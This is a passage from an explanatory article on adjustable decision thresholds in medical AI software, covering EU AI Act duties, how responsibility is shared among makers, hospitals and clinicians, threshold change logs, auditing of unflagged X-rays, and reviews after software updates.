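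Article 13 requires the maker to state how accurate the system is, what could change its accuracy and how to interpret its output. A single figure for recall or specificity is not enough if the hospital can change the threshold, because both vary with it. To comply, the maker would naturally publish figures for every setting it offers. The maker must also describe any changes it planned when the system was first assessed, much as it would in an FDA change plan.

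Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be aware of the risk of automation bias. A radiologist probably cannot interpret the absence of an alert correctly without knowing the threshold. But the right to override an output does not include a right to change the threshold, which would affect every patient X-rayed afterwards and not only the one whose alert the radiologist dismisses.

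Article 26 requires hospitals, which the Act calls deployers, to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is too short for investigating missed cancers. The English mammography data used to test CoDoC counted cancers found up to 39 months after screening. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not check what the software had done in most of those cases.

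Under Article 25 of the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on its maker's legal duties. Choosing a setting that the maker included in its original assessment shouldn't count as a substantial modification. Forcing the software to use a threshold outside the tested range might count, if the system then no longer met the Act's requirements. The hospital would run a greater risk of taking on the maker's duties if it used a triage product to dismiss X-rays without a human reading them, because that changes the product's purpose.

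The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is true of most diagnostic software. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Until then, a European hospital can use these articles as a checklist when buying software, but it can't rely on them to force a maker to publish figures for each setting.

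### Does an adjustable threshold shift the blame?

An adjustable threshold lets the maker defend itself easily by saying that the hospital chose the wrong setting. Epic made a similar argument in 2021, when it answered criticism of its sepsis model by citing the threshold the researchers had used. This defence is fair if the maker told users what to expect at that setting and the hospital ignored the information, but much less fair if the maker gave users no figures or advice.

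The FDA, the EU and WHO recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. In *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who may not have the time or attention to catch the system's errors.

Their example is a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when the software marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the software's rating could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A specialist who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the software was right.

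Whoever sets the threshold decides how often doctors face this choice. In the earlier example of 10,000 chest X-rays, the pneumothorax detector raised 320 false alarms at a threshold of 0.400 and 1,145 at 0.200. If each override required two minutes of paperwork, the paperwork would take 11 hours at the higher threshold and 38 at the lower. A hospital manager might choose the lower threshold to protect the hospital from lawsuits, leaving radiologists with the extra work and the risk of each override.

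Clinician review is an even weaker safeguard against a threshold that is too high, because a missed case, unlike a false alarm, produces no alert for a doctor to review. The doctor has to find the disease independently, and the English readers in the study by Taib and colleagues were much worse at this when they could see the software's marks. If the software dismisses images without a human reading, clinician review can't protect those patients.

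This is a good reason not to treat clinician review as sufficient, but it doesn't show that thresholds should be fixed. A fixed threshold that is too low would give the thyroid specialist the same unwanted alerts, with no way to reduce them. Clinicians also correct many false alarms, which would go uncorrected without their review.

A fairer arrangement would make people responsible for what they control and have the information to judge. The maker would be responsible for the scores and the published performance at each threshold. The hospital would be responsible for choosing a threshold that suits its patients and staff, and for checking the results. Clinicians would be responsible for their own reading and their responses to alerts, but not for a threshold they didn't choose and couldn't see.

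### Limits and a visible setting

A hospital can put these responsibilities into practice by restricting who can change the threshold and how far. For example, a department head might be allowed to choose among tested settings, while any other setting would need approval from a committee that includes the clinicians who handle the alerts. Temporary changes, such as the lower Friday threshold that a Kenyan radiologist suggested, should end automatically so that a setting meant for one weekend doesn't stay in place for months.

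Everyone who uses the output should be able to see the current setting, because it affects how likely disease is when there is no alert. At 3% prevalence, about one in 980 unflagged X-rays shows a pneumothorax at a threshold of 0.200, compared with one in 340 at 0.400. A short line on the screen could give the setting, when it last changed and how many cases the software is expected to miss.

### Change logs

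A useful log records the old and new thresholds, the software version, the date, the reason, and who requested and approved the change. It should also include the expected alert rate, so staff can tell whether the change worked as intended.

The hospital should store each patient's score and the threshold in force at the time, so that an investigator can tell whether the threshold caused a miss. Suppose an X-ray with a pneumothorax scored 0.32 and got no alert. If the threshold was 0.350, the setting caused the miss, because the software would have flagged the X-ray at 0.300. If the X-ray had scored 0.02 instead, no setting on the menu would have flagged it, and the fault would lie with the classifier or the image.

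Investigators need to be careful with this information, because almost any missed case would have been caught at some lower threshold. A hospital that lowered the threshold after every serious miss would eventually flag nearly everybody. Before lowering the threshold, a hospital should count how many extra false alarms the change would have caused over the same period.

The log also helps explain sudden changes in the alert rate. At a threshold of 0.300, the example hospital expects about 86 alerts per 1,000 X-rays, though the number would usually vary between 68 and 104 by chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.200 would raise the expected number to about 144. Staff who saw such a jump could check the log for a threshold change. If there was none, a software update or a new X-ray machine would be a more likely explanation.

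### Checking unflagged cases

To find out how much disease the software misses, someone has to check patients it did not flag, because counting alerts doesn't show missed cases. If radiologists read every X-ray anyway, the hospital can search their reports for pneumothoraces that the software did not flag. This takes little work, but it overlooks cases that both the radiologist and the software missed, so a second radiologist should re-read some of the unflagged X-rays without seeing the first report or the software's output.

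A simple random sample is an inefficient way to choose them. In the example hospital, the software at a threshold of 0.300 leaves 9,143 of 10,000 X-rays unflagged, and 15 of these show a pneumothorax:

| Score | Unflagged X-rays | Missed pneumothoraces | X-rays to read per miss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 to 0.300 | 217 | 3.6 | 60 |
| 0.200 to 0.250 | 362 | 2.7 | 134 |
| Below 0.200 | 8,564 | 8.7 | 984 |
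| All unflagged | 9,143 | 15 | 610 |

A random sample of 500 unflagged X-rays would probably contain one missed case or none. Finding none would be only weak reassurance, because there could still be up to about 55 missed cases among all 9,143. With 55 missed cases, recall would be about 84% instead of 95%.

Re-reading the 579 X-rays that score between 0.200 and 0.300 would find about six of the 15 misses. Those X-rays matter most for deciding whether to lower the threshold. But more than half of the misses score below 0.200, so the hospital should also re-read a random sample of X-rays from that group and scale up the result. If it re-read one in ten of those X-rays, each miss it found would represent about ten. The estimate would still be rough after one round, so the hospital should combine several rounds, provided the threshold and the software version stayed the same.

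When no human reads the unflagged images, these checks are much more important and more expensive. The hospital can also compare its records with later diagnoses, for example to see whether women whose mammograms the software did not flag were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. That costs less than re-reading thousands of scans, but the results arrive too late to help those women.

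### Reviews after updates

A hospital should treat every software update as a possible threshold change, even if the number on the settings page stays the same, because a new version can give the same patient a different score.

The maker is best placed to start the review, because it knows what has changed. In its December 2024 guidance on change plans, the FDA suggests that companies consider whether users can read about an update before installing it and whether they can refuse it. It also suggests planning how to return to the previous version if something goes wrong. A hospital could ask for all of this in its contract, along with the new version's performance at the hospital's current threshold.

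It could then run the new version alongside the old one for a week, without showing the new version's alerts to anyone, and compare the alert rates. If they differ, staff should review the X-rays that only one version flags before deciding whether to keep the threshold. An acceptable overall rate isn't enough, because the new version may flag the same number of patients but miss some that the old one would have caught.
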